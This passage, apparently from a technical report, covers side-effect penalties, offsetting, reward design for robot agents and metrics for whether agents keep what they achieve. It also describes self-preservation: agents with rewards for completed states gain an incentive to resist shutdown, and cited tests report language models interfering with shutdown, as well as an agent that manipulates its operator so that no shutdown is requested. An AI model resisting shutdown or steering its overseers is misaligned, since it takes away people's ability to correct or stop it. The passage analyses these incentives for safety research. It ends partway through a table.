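| Inaction for one step; 1 for the first placement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a reward for the first placement, the robot prefers UNDO to HOLD. A reward for the last state prevents this, but the robot then waits until step 10 to place the cup, because it loses 0.1 for each earlier step with the cup up. A reward of 0.3 for each step with the cup up outweighs the penalty, so HOLD is best. The one-step baseline also favors leaving the cup in place, since the robot receives one penalty for placing it and would receive another for removing it.

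### The vase on the conveyor belt

The agent that puts the vase back on the conveyor belt faces the same choice as the robot that takes down its cup. In the 2018 version, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the vase soon breaks in the baseline. The agent then keeps being penalized for the intact vase unless it puts the vase back, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

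In a simplified calculation, the agent receives a penalty of $c$ for each step that ends with the vase off the belt and no penalty otherwise. It removes the vase at step 2. Its total penalty is $19c$ if it leaves the vase off the belt and $2c$ if it puts the vase back at step 4.

| Task reward | Keep the vase off | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for removing it | $50 - 19c$ | $50 - 2c$ |
| $r$ for each step with the vase off the belt | $19(r - c)$ | $2(r - c)$ |

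With the one-off reward, any positive penalty makes it better to put the vase back than to keep it off. At $c = 1$, the agent earns 48 for putting it back and 31 for keeping it off. Raising the reward from 50 to 5,000 wouldn't help, because the agent gets the full amount in both cases.

With the reward per step, keeping the vase off the belt is better whenever $r$ is greater than $c$. If $r$ is less than $c$, both totals are negative and the agent leaves the vase on the belt to break, so the designer at least sees that the task reward is too small. Discounting doesn't change the threshold, since the reward and the penalty occur at the same steps.

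Subtracting 50 from the reward for putting the vase back would also work here, but only if the penalty $c$ is small. The agent would then earn $-2c$ for replacing the vase, which is less than $50 - 19c$ when $c$ is below about 2.94. This limit falls as the episode gets longer, because a fixed deduction has to outweigh all the penalties still to come.

### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable.

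They compared three measures of deviation:

- Unreachability is high when the agent can't easily get from the current state to the baseline.
- Relative reachability is the average loss, over all states, in how easily the agent can reach them compared with the baseline.
- Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, compares how much return the agent could still get under a set of other reward functions.

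Relative reachability and attainable utility each come in two versions, one that penalizes only decreases and one that penalizes increases as well. The table lists the worlds where each combination produced the unwanted behavior.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | box | vase, box | box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | box | box | box |
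| Relative reachability, discounted, decreases only | sushi | vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, all changes | sushi | vase | none |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | sushi | vase, in some runs | none |
| Attainable utility, all changes | sushi | vase | none |

Unreachability fails in the box world because both ways of pushing the box make the old state unreachable. The penalty is at its maximum for both, so the agent takes the shorter route. The same flaw explains why unreachability passes the sushi test with a starting-state baseline. The agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and interfering doesn't reduce it.

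Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting even with inaction since the start. The measure is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $R(x; y)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In a deterministic world, the undiscounted version of $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 otherwise. The discounted version is $\gamma_r^n$ if the trip takes $n$ steps.

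Suppose the vase has only three states: on the belt, off the belt and broken. In the baseline it has already broken, so only "broken" is reachable. In the actual world it is off the belt, and the agent can still reach all three states. Because no reachable state has been lost, the undiscounted penalty is 0, as it is for any reversible action, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

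When $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and breaking the vase takes two steps, "broken" is slightly harder to reach than from the baseline. The penalty is $(1 - 0.99^2)/3$, or about 0.007 per step, which is enough to make offsetting worthwhile. If increases in reachability are also penalized, the undiscounted penalty is two thirds, because the agent can reach two states with an intact vase that it can't reach from the baseline.

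However, the undiscounted measure ignores any mess the agent could clean up, even if the agent never does. A robot could empty all the cupboards onto the floor without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the one-step baseline for designers who want to penalize reversible changes too.

The tests show that the penalty causes the offsetting. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior. With a penalty that measured discounted relative reachability against a baseline of inaction since the start, it scored 0 even at the best of eight weights between 0.1 and 300. Designers should expect less success in practice than the tests found, because Krakovna and colleagues chose each weight using a measure of true performance that the agent never saw, and a designer who had such a measure wouldn't need the penalty.

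### When the agent should undo its own actions

The one-step baseline looks best in these tests, but it removes all reasons for offsetting, including good ones. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase, so the agent should undo its earlier action by closing the door.

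Suppose an agent opens a door and the wind later breaks a vase. A one-step comparison would miss this side effect because the vase is still intact right after the door opens, and by the time it breaks, the open door is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. With these rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door.

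However, the agent pays this penalty when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Suppose reaching the store is worth 10, the broken vase costs 4, and closing the door costs 1 in lost time. The returns, leaving out any other penalties, are:

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction for one step, with rollouts | $10 - 4 = 6$ | $10 - 4 - 1 = 5$ |
| Inaction since the start | $10 - 4 = 6$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |

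Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the one-step baseline includes the broken vase. If the measure also penalizes improvements, closing the door adds another penalty of 4, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the comparison is with a house whose door never opened, so closing the door avoids the penalty.

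Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives a more worrying example. A car accelerates toward its destination while a pedestrian crosses at a red light ahead. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates. Hitting the pedestrian then becomes the default outcome, so the agent would probably incur a second penalty for braking.

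Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a car is moving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that an agent driving this car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

### Rewarding every state in which the task is complete

Saving the vase is part of the task and the reason for taking it off the belt, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. No baseline can distinguish the two cases from the state of the world alone, because the difference depends on what the designer wants.

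Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose using the task reward to make the distinction. The designer uses inaction since the start as the baseline, which permits all offsetting, and rewards every state in which the task is complete. The agent then closes the door to avoid the penalty but leaves the vase off the belt to keep earning the reward. They argue that this is a reasonable demand on the designer, who can't list everything the agent should avoid but does have to specify what it should achieve.

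The designer still has to choose $r$ without knowing exactly how large $c$ will be. The penalty may also grow as the consequences of success accumulate. For example, if someone puts flowers in the rescued vase, the world differs further from one in which the vase broke. The reward has to exceed the penalty in every state that the designer wants the agent to preserve, including the later ones.

For designers who can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has received 50 for rescuing the vase, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent incurs a penalty for putting it back and no penalty for keeping it. In the door example, the agent receives the reward only at the store, so it still closes the door on the way.

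Restarting the baseline at each reward requires rewards that are rare and mark real successes. If the agent were rewarded at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the one-step baseline, so this remedy can't be combined with per-step rewards. Shaping rewards would cause the same problem. Restarting can also make damage the agent did on the way to success part of the new baseline, so Vika recommends checking for delayed effects whenever the baseline restarts and again at the end.

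Restarting the baseline doesn't prevent double-counting either. Suppose the robot earns a bonus $b$ for every placement. After the first placement, the baseline has the cup on the shelf, so the robot is penalized $c$ for each of the $m$ steps the cup is off it. Removing and replacing the cup then gains $b - mc$. This is the same formula as for a reward per step, with $c$ in place of $r$.

### Two objections to the state reward

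Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding every completed state. One is that a completed state can still contain damage, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept that damage.

The cup example shows how large the problem is. Suppose the robot can reach the shelf quickly by a route that scratches the floor, or take $k$ steps longer and leave the floor intact. The scratch adds $e$ to the penalty at every step once the cup is up. If the quick route leaves $n$ steps with the cup on the shelf, it earns $n(r - c - e)$, and the careful route earns $(n - k)(r - c)$. The robot takes the careful route only if

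$$e > \frac{k\,(r - c)}{n}$$

With $n = 10$, $k = 2$ and $c = 1$, a reward of 2 per step makes the robot careful whenever $e$ is above 0.2. A reward of 11 raises that threshold to 2. The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how far $r$ exceeds $c$. If there is no careful route, the robot refuses to do the damage only when $r$ is between $c$ and $c + e$, and a designer who doesn't know these numbers may easily miss that range.

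A large one-off reward can also outweigh damage, so this problem isn't unique to rewarding states. But a state reward only works if it exceeds $c$, so the designer can't avoid the problem by making the reward small.

Lindner and colleagues also object that many tasks have no distinct state that marks completion. The agent instead earns rewards at various points in the episode, as a courier robot does for each delivery. This is less of a problem when deliveries leave a record, because the designer can then penalize the robot for taking a parcel back, just as for removing the cup.

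The objection is stronger when the valuable result is spread over many consequences. Suppose a robot earns reward for warning people to leave a building. The people standing outside deviate from the baseline, so the robot could reduce its penalty by telling them to go back in. Rewarding the robot for having given the warning wouldn't prevent this, because that would still be true after they went back in. The designer would have to reward the robot for people being outside, and perhaps for other consequences too. As Lindner and colleagues explain, tasks usually have more consequences than a designer can reward individually.

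Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be allowed to undo anything except the consequences of reaching the goal. It could close the front door, since the open door isn't a consequence of reaching the store, but it wouldn't be allowed to send people back into the building. This captures the distinction well, but it requires a causal graph of the environment. They leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

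### The incentive to guard the result and avoid shutdown

The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the result.

Suppose the robot has had the cup on the shelf since step 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start. Someone may switch the robot off after step 4, which ends all its rewards and penalties but leaves the cup where it is. Alternatively, a customer may take the cup at step 5 and keep it. The table shows how each event changes the robot's return, compared with HOLD.

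| Task reward | Someone switches the robot off | A customer takes the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first placement | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 for each placement, −1 for each removal | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 per step on the shelf | −1.2 | −1.2 |

With the reward per step, either event would lose the robot $r - c$ on each of six steps, or 1.2 in total, so the robot gains from preventing the event if it gives up less reward than that to do so. A smaller $r - c$ weakens this incentive. With $r = 0.11$ the robot would lose only 0.06, but then a small error in the estimate of $c$ could make it take the cup down.

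The incentive also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses theorems in which patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its off switch. If the cup task never ends and the robot earns a net reward of 0.2 per step, staying on is worth 2 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 with 0.99.

The gains of 0.6 are a problem too, because they reward the robot for getting someone to switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers both cases. An agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably prevent the press, and one that expects to do better if it is pressed will cause the press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake.

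A designer could try to make the robot indifferent to being switched off after step 4 by giving it a reward of 1.2 when that happens. This works only if the robot expects exactly 1.2 from staying on. If it expects a customer to take the cup soon, it expects less than that, so it would rather be off. The designer could instead make the reward depend on whether someone asks the robot to switch off, for example by deducting more than 1.2 if it resists the request. Thorstad compares such conditional behavior to that of his dog, which likes to eat what it finds but drops it when asked.

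The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) suggests a different remedy. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes the game as showing how an agent's uncertainty about its objective affects its incentive to allow interruption. Suppose the robot believes that leaving the cup up is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Ignoring people is then worth 0.1 on average. If a person knows which value is correct and will stop the robot only in the bad case, letting them decide is worth 0.7 on average. A fixed reward for "the cup is on the shelf" removes this advantage because it makes the robot certain of what the cup's position is worth.

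### How strong the evidence on shutdown is

General arguments suggest that many goals give an agent reason to avoid being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem about agents moving through a small environment. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so entering it is optimal only under rather particular reward functions. The paper also points out that it takes a further argument to conclude that an agent would disempower people. The designer of the cup robot needs less theory, because they can calculate exactly what the robot would lose by being shut down.

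Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, managed to continue in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

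Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for catastrophic shutdown resistance. It is one study of one harmless task, and researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The experiment is also little evidence about whether agents would resist shutdown to guard a finished result, because the models still had problems to solve. Almost any task reward, including a single reward for success, gives an agent with unfinished work a reason to stay on. The objection to state rewards is that they give the agent a reason to stay on even after the work is done.

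An agent can also allow shutdown while preventing people from asking for it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with shutdown requests, would give full marks to an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one. Similarly, a robot might hand over the cup whenever a customer asks but hide it where customers don't look.

### Whether the side-effect penalty helps

Whether the penalty stops the robot from disabling its off switch depends on the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested different measures in a gridworld where the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch. When the penalty compared the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, agents disabled the switch if relative reachability or attainable utility counted only decreases, but not if all changes counted.

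An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so, as Turner and colleagues explain, disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only decreases doesn't penalize this. But counting only decreases is also what makes undiscounted relative reachability safe from offsetting. That version left the vase alone but disabled the off switch, while the version that didn't disable the switch put the vase back.

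The one-step baseline has trouble with the off-switch too, because shutdown comes later. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now changes the value of staying on by only 1. Compared with being shut down, disabling the switch changes that value by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments. Rollouts can capture the full difference by predicting what happens if the agent remains idle. The version without rollouts failed their off-switch test.

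The choice of baseline also affects a customer who wants the cup. Inaction since the start, the baseline that encourages the robot to close the door, doesn't penalize the robot for blocking the customer, because the cup would never have been on the shelf and the customer would have gone home without one anyway. Under the one-step baseline, the robot is penalized for blocking, because doing nothing would let the customer take the cup.

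### Ending payment at handover

A natural limit is to stop giving reward once a person takes over responsibility for the result. After that, the robot loses no reward if someone moves the cup or switches the robot off. If a customer taking the cup counts as a handover, the robot also has less reason to guard the cup beforehand.

The designer has to end the penalty when the task reward ends. Suppose the reward of 0.3 per step stops after step 5 but the penalty of 0.1 per step continues until step 10. The robot can then avoid a total penalty of 0.5 by taking the cup down at step 6, just as the agent with the vase did after collecting its reward of 50. If the robot has other work to do and the penalty must continue, the designer can restart the baseline at the handover, so that removing the cup incurs a penalty.

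The robot may also delay the handover, because it receives a net reward of 0.2 for every step it makes the person wait. Fixing the handover time prevents this. If the time isn't fixed, the designer can add a reward of 0.2 at the handover for each remaining step, which makes an early handover as good as a late one.

Rewarding the robot for preparing the handover may make the delay worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If the agent also earns reward for steps toward shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

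Ending the episode at the handover, or at the first success, leaves no time for offsetting, but some penalties then count the end of the episode as a side effect. Turner and colleagues' agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode and left them unable to achieve anything else. The penalty for this loss was $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty term, so finishing was worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agents never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

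### Penalties outside gridworlds

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld. Approximations help somewhat. In the largest puzzle in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, the exact method ran out of memory, while a neural-network version reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures remain limited to fairly simple environments because they require the agent to observe the full state, which it can't do in open-ended ones.

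*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating the agents rather than when training them. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorized. Any other successful change counts as collateral damage. Such changes occurred in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal, and in 4.1 percent of those with unambiguous instructions.

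A penalty based on this list would avoid the vase problem, because the task's own changes are authorized and incur no penalty. Reversing one of them would usually count as a new unauthorized change. Like the one-step baseline, however, this penalty gives the agent no credit for repairing damage. If the agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, both changes are penalized unless the designer has authorized repairs. Someone must also write the list for every task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

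*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests an explicit penalty on language-model agents that do favors for one another. Some of the favors are traps that can harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of these favors that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

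A penalty can suppress useful behavior much more than this. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, simulate an agent that can smash a large vat on the way to its goal. In one version, a person is trapped inside. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person at a rate of 0.987, because the vat was in its way. Adding a side-effect penalty reduced the rate to 0.003. Also adding a reward based on the person's situation raised it to 0.998, and the agent still spared the vat when nobody was inside. The designers had to reward the valuable effect explicitly, as with the vase.

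*RLVP* (2026) reports that when agents were trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. It recommends using the outcome reward to train the agent to complete the task, and the penalty only to influence how the agent does it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of the penalty while the agent is running. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default such as doing nothing. After each step, the weight changes by

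$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the harm rate the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a fully harmful step raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in twenty is harmful. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

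This solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but not the problem with the door. Closing the door differs from doing nothing, so any overseer that scores the two differently adds to the penalty for closing it. If the vase breaks and the weight rises, the agent becomes more likely to stay at home next time. But if it does go out and leave the door open, it is even less likely to turn back and close the door.

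## Testing whether a trained agent keeps what it achieved

A designer can calculate which behavior a reward favors, but a trained agent doesn't always learn that behavior. It may learn one that earns less reward, or it may try to keep the cup on the shelf but drop it because its grip is poor. The designer should run the trained agent for many episodes and check what happens after it first succeeds.

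### Log the goal condition at every step

The test program should record $g_t$ after every step and let each episode run to its time limit. It should also record the task reward, any side-effect penalty, and whether the gripper was touching the cup, because these help explain why an achievement was lost.

The log should start with $g_0$, the value before the robot acts. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) tests robot policies in 200 simulated scenarios. With every policy, the same five scenarios register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful. A policy that never moved would therefore score 2.5 percent. The paper excludes every success in the first second.

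A loose goal condition can cause a similar error that lasts the whole episode. *LeWAM* (2026) shows a run in which a cube stayed within 4 centimeters of its goal throughout. The run counted as a success even though the gripper never reached its target position. Such a run would pass any test of persistence. The paper adds a check on the gripper and reports how often a policy that takes no action succeeds.

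A good log also shows whether a robot reached the goal and lost it or never reached it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) includes an automatic report on four attempts to hang a wrench on a hook. No attempt ended with the wrench in place, and the median final distance was 39.8 centimeters. But the report gives a closest distance of 1.4 centimeters and records that one attempt reached the goal position and then lost it.

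### Report success at any time and at the last step

ManiSkill, a robotics simulator, records both rates. Its "success_once" is true if the task was successful at any point in the episode, and "success_at_end" is true if it was successful at the final step. According to its documentation, users should stop the environment from resetting on success during evaluation. Otherwise the first success would end the episode, and the two rates would always be equal.

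Suppose the cup robot runs for 100 episodes and succeeds at some time in 90 of them and at the last step in 60. In 30 episodes, then, the cup reached the shelf but wasn't there at the end, so at least 30 episodes contain a loss. The number could be as high as 90, because the robot may also have lost the cup and put it back in any of the 60 episodes that ended in success.

An episode can also contain more than one loss without changing the two rates. As with the charge for undoing, placements minus losses equal $g_T$ in each episode, so over the 100 episodes placements must exceed losses by 60. A robot with 90 placements and 30 losses meets this condition, and so does one with 450 placements and 390 losses.

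ManiSkill's documentation says that success at any time is generally the only metric that matters for policies that learn from demonstrations, and that researchers typically report it. Its page on reinforcement learning lists the same metrics without this advice. The advice makes sense for comparing new results with published ones. It may also reflect the training data, since a demonstration that stops soon after success shows little about what to do next.

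The advice is also reasonable if another program will stop the robot at its first success. If the robot will keep running, the designer needs the second rate too, no matter how the robot learned.

### How other benchmarks count success

*Meta-World* (2019) is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which success usually depends on how far an object is from its goal. Later papers score agents on it in different ways. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original rule, under which an episode succeeds if the object is close enough at any point. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) checks for success only at the last step, to better match real deployment. *Hierarchical Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Automated Macro-Action Discovery* (2024) averages success over the episode, which also gives credit for speed.

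CYCLE, for example, would score 1 under the original rule, 0 under the last-step rule and 0.5 if success is averaged over the episode. Readers therefore can't compare two Meta-World success rates without checking which rule each paper used.

Robotics researchers commonly seem to count an episode as successful if the robot meets the goal at any point. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) calls this the standard convention when rewards are sparse, and *ManipScope* (2026) records success when the robot meets the success conditions during execution. *SOLE-R1* (2026) explicitly counts temporary successes, such as briefly lifting an object. *F4R* (2026) is stricter, requiring the goal to hold at the end of the episode and the result to remain stable after the robot lets go.

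If the test program stops at the first success, nobody can calculate afterwards how often the agent kept what it achieved. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), the evaluation was supposed to require the goal to hold for 300 steps. But the software that ran the robot's skills interrupted each skill at the first step that met the goal, so the 300-step requirement didn't affect any reported success. In one case, the evaluation counted a block as stored while it was still falling at about 1.66 meters per second, or roughly 8 centimeters per control step, and didn't check whether it stayed where it landed.

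### Published gaps between the two rates

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) reports both rates for the same policies. A simulated robot picks up objects, places them, and opens and closes a fridge and a drawer in furnished apartments. Each episode has 200 steps. Some policies learned by reinforcement learning, and others learned by imitating the first group's successful episodes. The table gives success at any time, then success at the last step.

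| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up groceries, training apartments | 51.88% → 37.70% | 44.64% → 42.36% |
| Place groceries, new apartments | 58.63% → 33.04% | 56.75% → 52.08% |
| Close the fridge, training apartments | 86.81% → 25.00% | 86.90% → 29.96% |
| Open the fridge, new apartments | 88.10% → 37.30% | 53.67% → 1.49% |
| Close the drawer, training apartments | 88.79% → 88.79% | 88.39% → 88.39% |

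(For groceries, the reinforcement-learning column shows a single policy that handles all objects.)

The gap ranges from zero for the drawer to more than 60 percentage points for the fridge. The fridge results show that following the ManiSkill advice can hide large losses in policies trained on demonstrations.

Most of these losses, however, came from the robot exceeding a limit on its total collision force rather than undoing its work. Success requires staying below this limit, and the total can only grow, so a robot that exceeds the limit after succeeding can't regain success. Every loss in the two fridge tasks involved exceeding the limit. In the grocery-picking task, the reinforcement-learning policy exceeded it after success in 12.40 percent of episodes and dropped the object for good without exceeding the limit in only 1.79 percent. A designer should therefore log each part of the success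 condition separately, because a robot that creates a safety problem by pressing too hard on a closed fridge may still leave it closed.

The imitation policies kept more of their successes with groceries, probably because Shukla and colleagues removed demonstrations in which the robot exceeded the force limit, even if it did so after succeeding. They chose each reinforcement-learning policy from its training run by how often it succeeded at any point in an episode, so the selection did not favor policies that kept their results.

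The choice of success rate often changes the ranking. Shukla and colleagues compare three kinds of policy: reinforcement learning with a separate policy for each object, reinforcement learning with one policy for all objects, and imitation. They compare them on picking and placing in three household tasks and two sets of apartments, which makes 12 comparisons. Switching to success at the last step changes the order in 10 of these, but it changes first place in only three, where the leading policies are within about two percentage points of each other. The largest reversal is in the second row of the table, where reinforcement learning goes from 2 points ahead of imitation to 19 points behind.

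Their data also include episodes in which the robot achieved the goal, lost it and achieved it again. When the all-object policy placed a bowl on a table in the training apartments, 20.24 percent of episodes ended in success after the bowl had left the goal region at least once. These were about a third of the episodes that succeeded at the last step, and neither success rate distinguishes them from the rest.

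### Count losses and measure how long the goal holds

Three more measures come directly from the log:

- the number of losses, which are steps where $g_{t-1}$ is true and $g_t$ is false
- the longest hold, which is the largest number of consecutive steps with $g$ true
- the share of steps with $g$ true, both over the whole episode and from the first success onward.

The designer needs all three measures because each one misses something. UNDO and LATE both have a longest hold of one step and spend 10 percent of the episode in the goal, but UNDO has one loss and LATE has none. Measuring the share of time in the goal from the first success onward also separates them, giving 10 percent for UNDO and 100 percent for LATE.

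A flickering sensor can produce false losses. The designer could ignore very short gaps, but this would also hide fast cycles, such as those of the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball.

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, report how often an agent reaches the goal at any time in an episode and how many steps it spends there, for four methods on nine simulated tasks. On six of the tasks, the method that reaches the goal most often isn't the one that spends the most steps there, although many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

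In the PusherHard task, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target. Agents that always aimed for the final target during training got the cylinder there in 69.0 percent of episodes, compared with 47.7 percent for agents that practiced with intermediate targets. But after the cylinder first reached the target, the agents that always aimed for the final target kept it there for only 39 percent of the remaining steps, compared with 66 percent for the agents that practiced with intermediate targets. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that each intermediate target stayed the same for 25 steps, so those agents often practiced staying at a target after reaching it.

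The gap between reaching a goal and staying there can be even larger. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a goal as quickly as possible. A simulated humanoid reached its target in 100 percent of episodes but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target and fell over. An arm that had to push a cube to a target succeeded in about 90 percent of episodes, but hit the cube so hard that it slid past the target.

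Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then changed the objective to being in the goal for $k$ steps in a row. They measured an exit probability $p$, the chance that an agent that has met this requirement is outside the goal at a later step, using the step where this chance is highest. For the arm, $p$ fell from about 1 with $k=1$ to 0.30 with $k=4$ and almost 0 with $k=32$. For the humanoid, which has to keep its balance, it was still about 0.43 with $k=32$. They prove that

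$$\text{expected steps in the goal} \geq (1-p)\,(H - \bar{T})$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\bar{T}$ is the average number of steps needed to meet the requirement, counting failures as $H$. For example, an agent with $p = 0.43$ that needs 200 of 1,000 steps on average will spend at least 456 steps in the goal.

A designer who looks only at the number of losses can judge an agent too harshly, because some losses are minor. In the same experiments, a four-legged robot trained only to arrive quickly ran slightly past its target and turned back, but it still spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps in the goal.

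*RoboEval* (2025) finds similar disagreement between success and other measures. Across eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best on only 33 percent of the other metrics. On safety metrics, such as how often an object slipped, three or four different policies ranked first, depending on the task.

### Change the time limit

CYCLE fails with a limit of ten steps but passes with a limit of nine, so success at the last step may depend on luck. The designer should test several limits, including some much longer than those used in training.

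If an agent can't see how much time is left, its result under a shorter limit can be read from the existing log, because $g_t$ is the result it would have had with a limit of $t$ steps. Testing a longer limit requires new runs. If every limit from 1 to $T$ is equally likely, the average success rate at the last step equals the share of steps spent in the goal, which is 50 percent for CYCLE.

The cup robot can see which step it is on, so the designer also has to rerun it with each new limit and tell it that limit. If the robot has trained only on ten-step episodes, it may fail at step 11 because the situation is unfamiliar. Training with varied limits avoids this problem.

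A robot that is given the limit can still cheat this test. The improved version of CYCLE always leaves the cup up at the end, and LATE waits until the last step whatever the limit is. Stopping some episodes without warning would catch both, and the designer can simulate this by checking $g_t$ at random steps in the log.

The time limit also affects the rate of success at any time. *FailPoint-X* (2026) reports that the same robot policy succeeded in 77.2 percent of episodes within 1,200 steps, but in only 62.2 percent within a shorter limit based on the length of the demonstrations. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) notes that a short limit can count an agent as failing when it would have reached the goal later. A longer limit can't lower the rate of success at any time, but it can raise or lower the rate of success at the last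 step. If the last-step rate keeps falling as the limit grows, the agent probably isn't keeping what it achieves.

### Compare return with success

The final check is whether the reward is causing the losses. The designer can calculate the highest return possible without losing the achievement and look for episodes that earn more. In the earlier example with a bonus of 10 per placement and 1 per step, that limit is 20, which HOLD earns, while the improved version of CYCLE earns 56. Both have perfect success rates, whether success is measured at any time or at the last step, but a return above 20 shows that the robot was rewarded for repeating the placement.

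Any of four quite different robots could have produced the 100 episodes, in which 90 succeed at some point and 60 are successful at the end. Each robot fails to place the cup in the other ten episodes.

| Robot | Reward | 60 episodes that end in success | 30 episodes that lose the cup for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 1 per step on the shelf | HOLD | the cup falls at step 5 |
| Indifferent | 1 for the first placement | HOLD | UNDO |
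| Cycling | 1 per placement | improved CYCLE | CYCLE |
| Offsetting | 1 for the first placement, minus 0.1 per step on the shelf | LATE | UNDO |

The other measures distinguish between them. The longest hold is an average over the 90 successful episodes, and the share of steps covers all 100 episodes.

| Robot | Losses | Longest hold | Share of steps in the goal | Return with a loss | Return of HOLD |
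|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 30 | 8.0 | 72% | 4 | 10 |
| Indifferent | 30 | 7.0 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Cycling | 390 | 1.7 | 51% | 5 | 1 |
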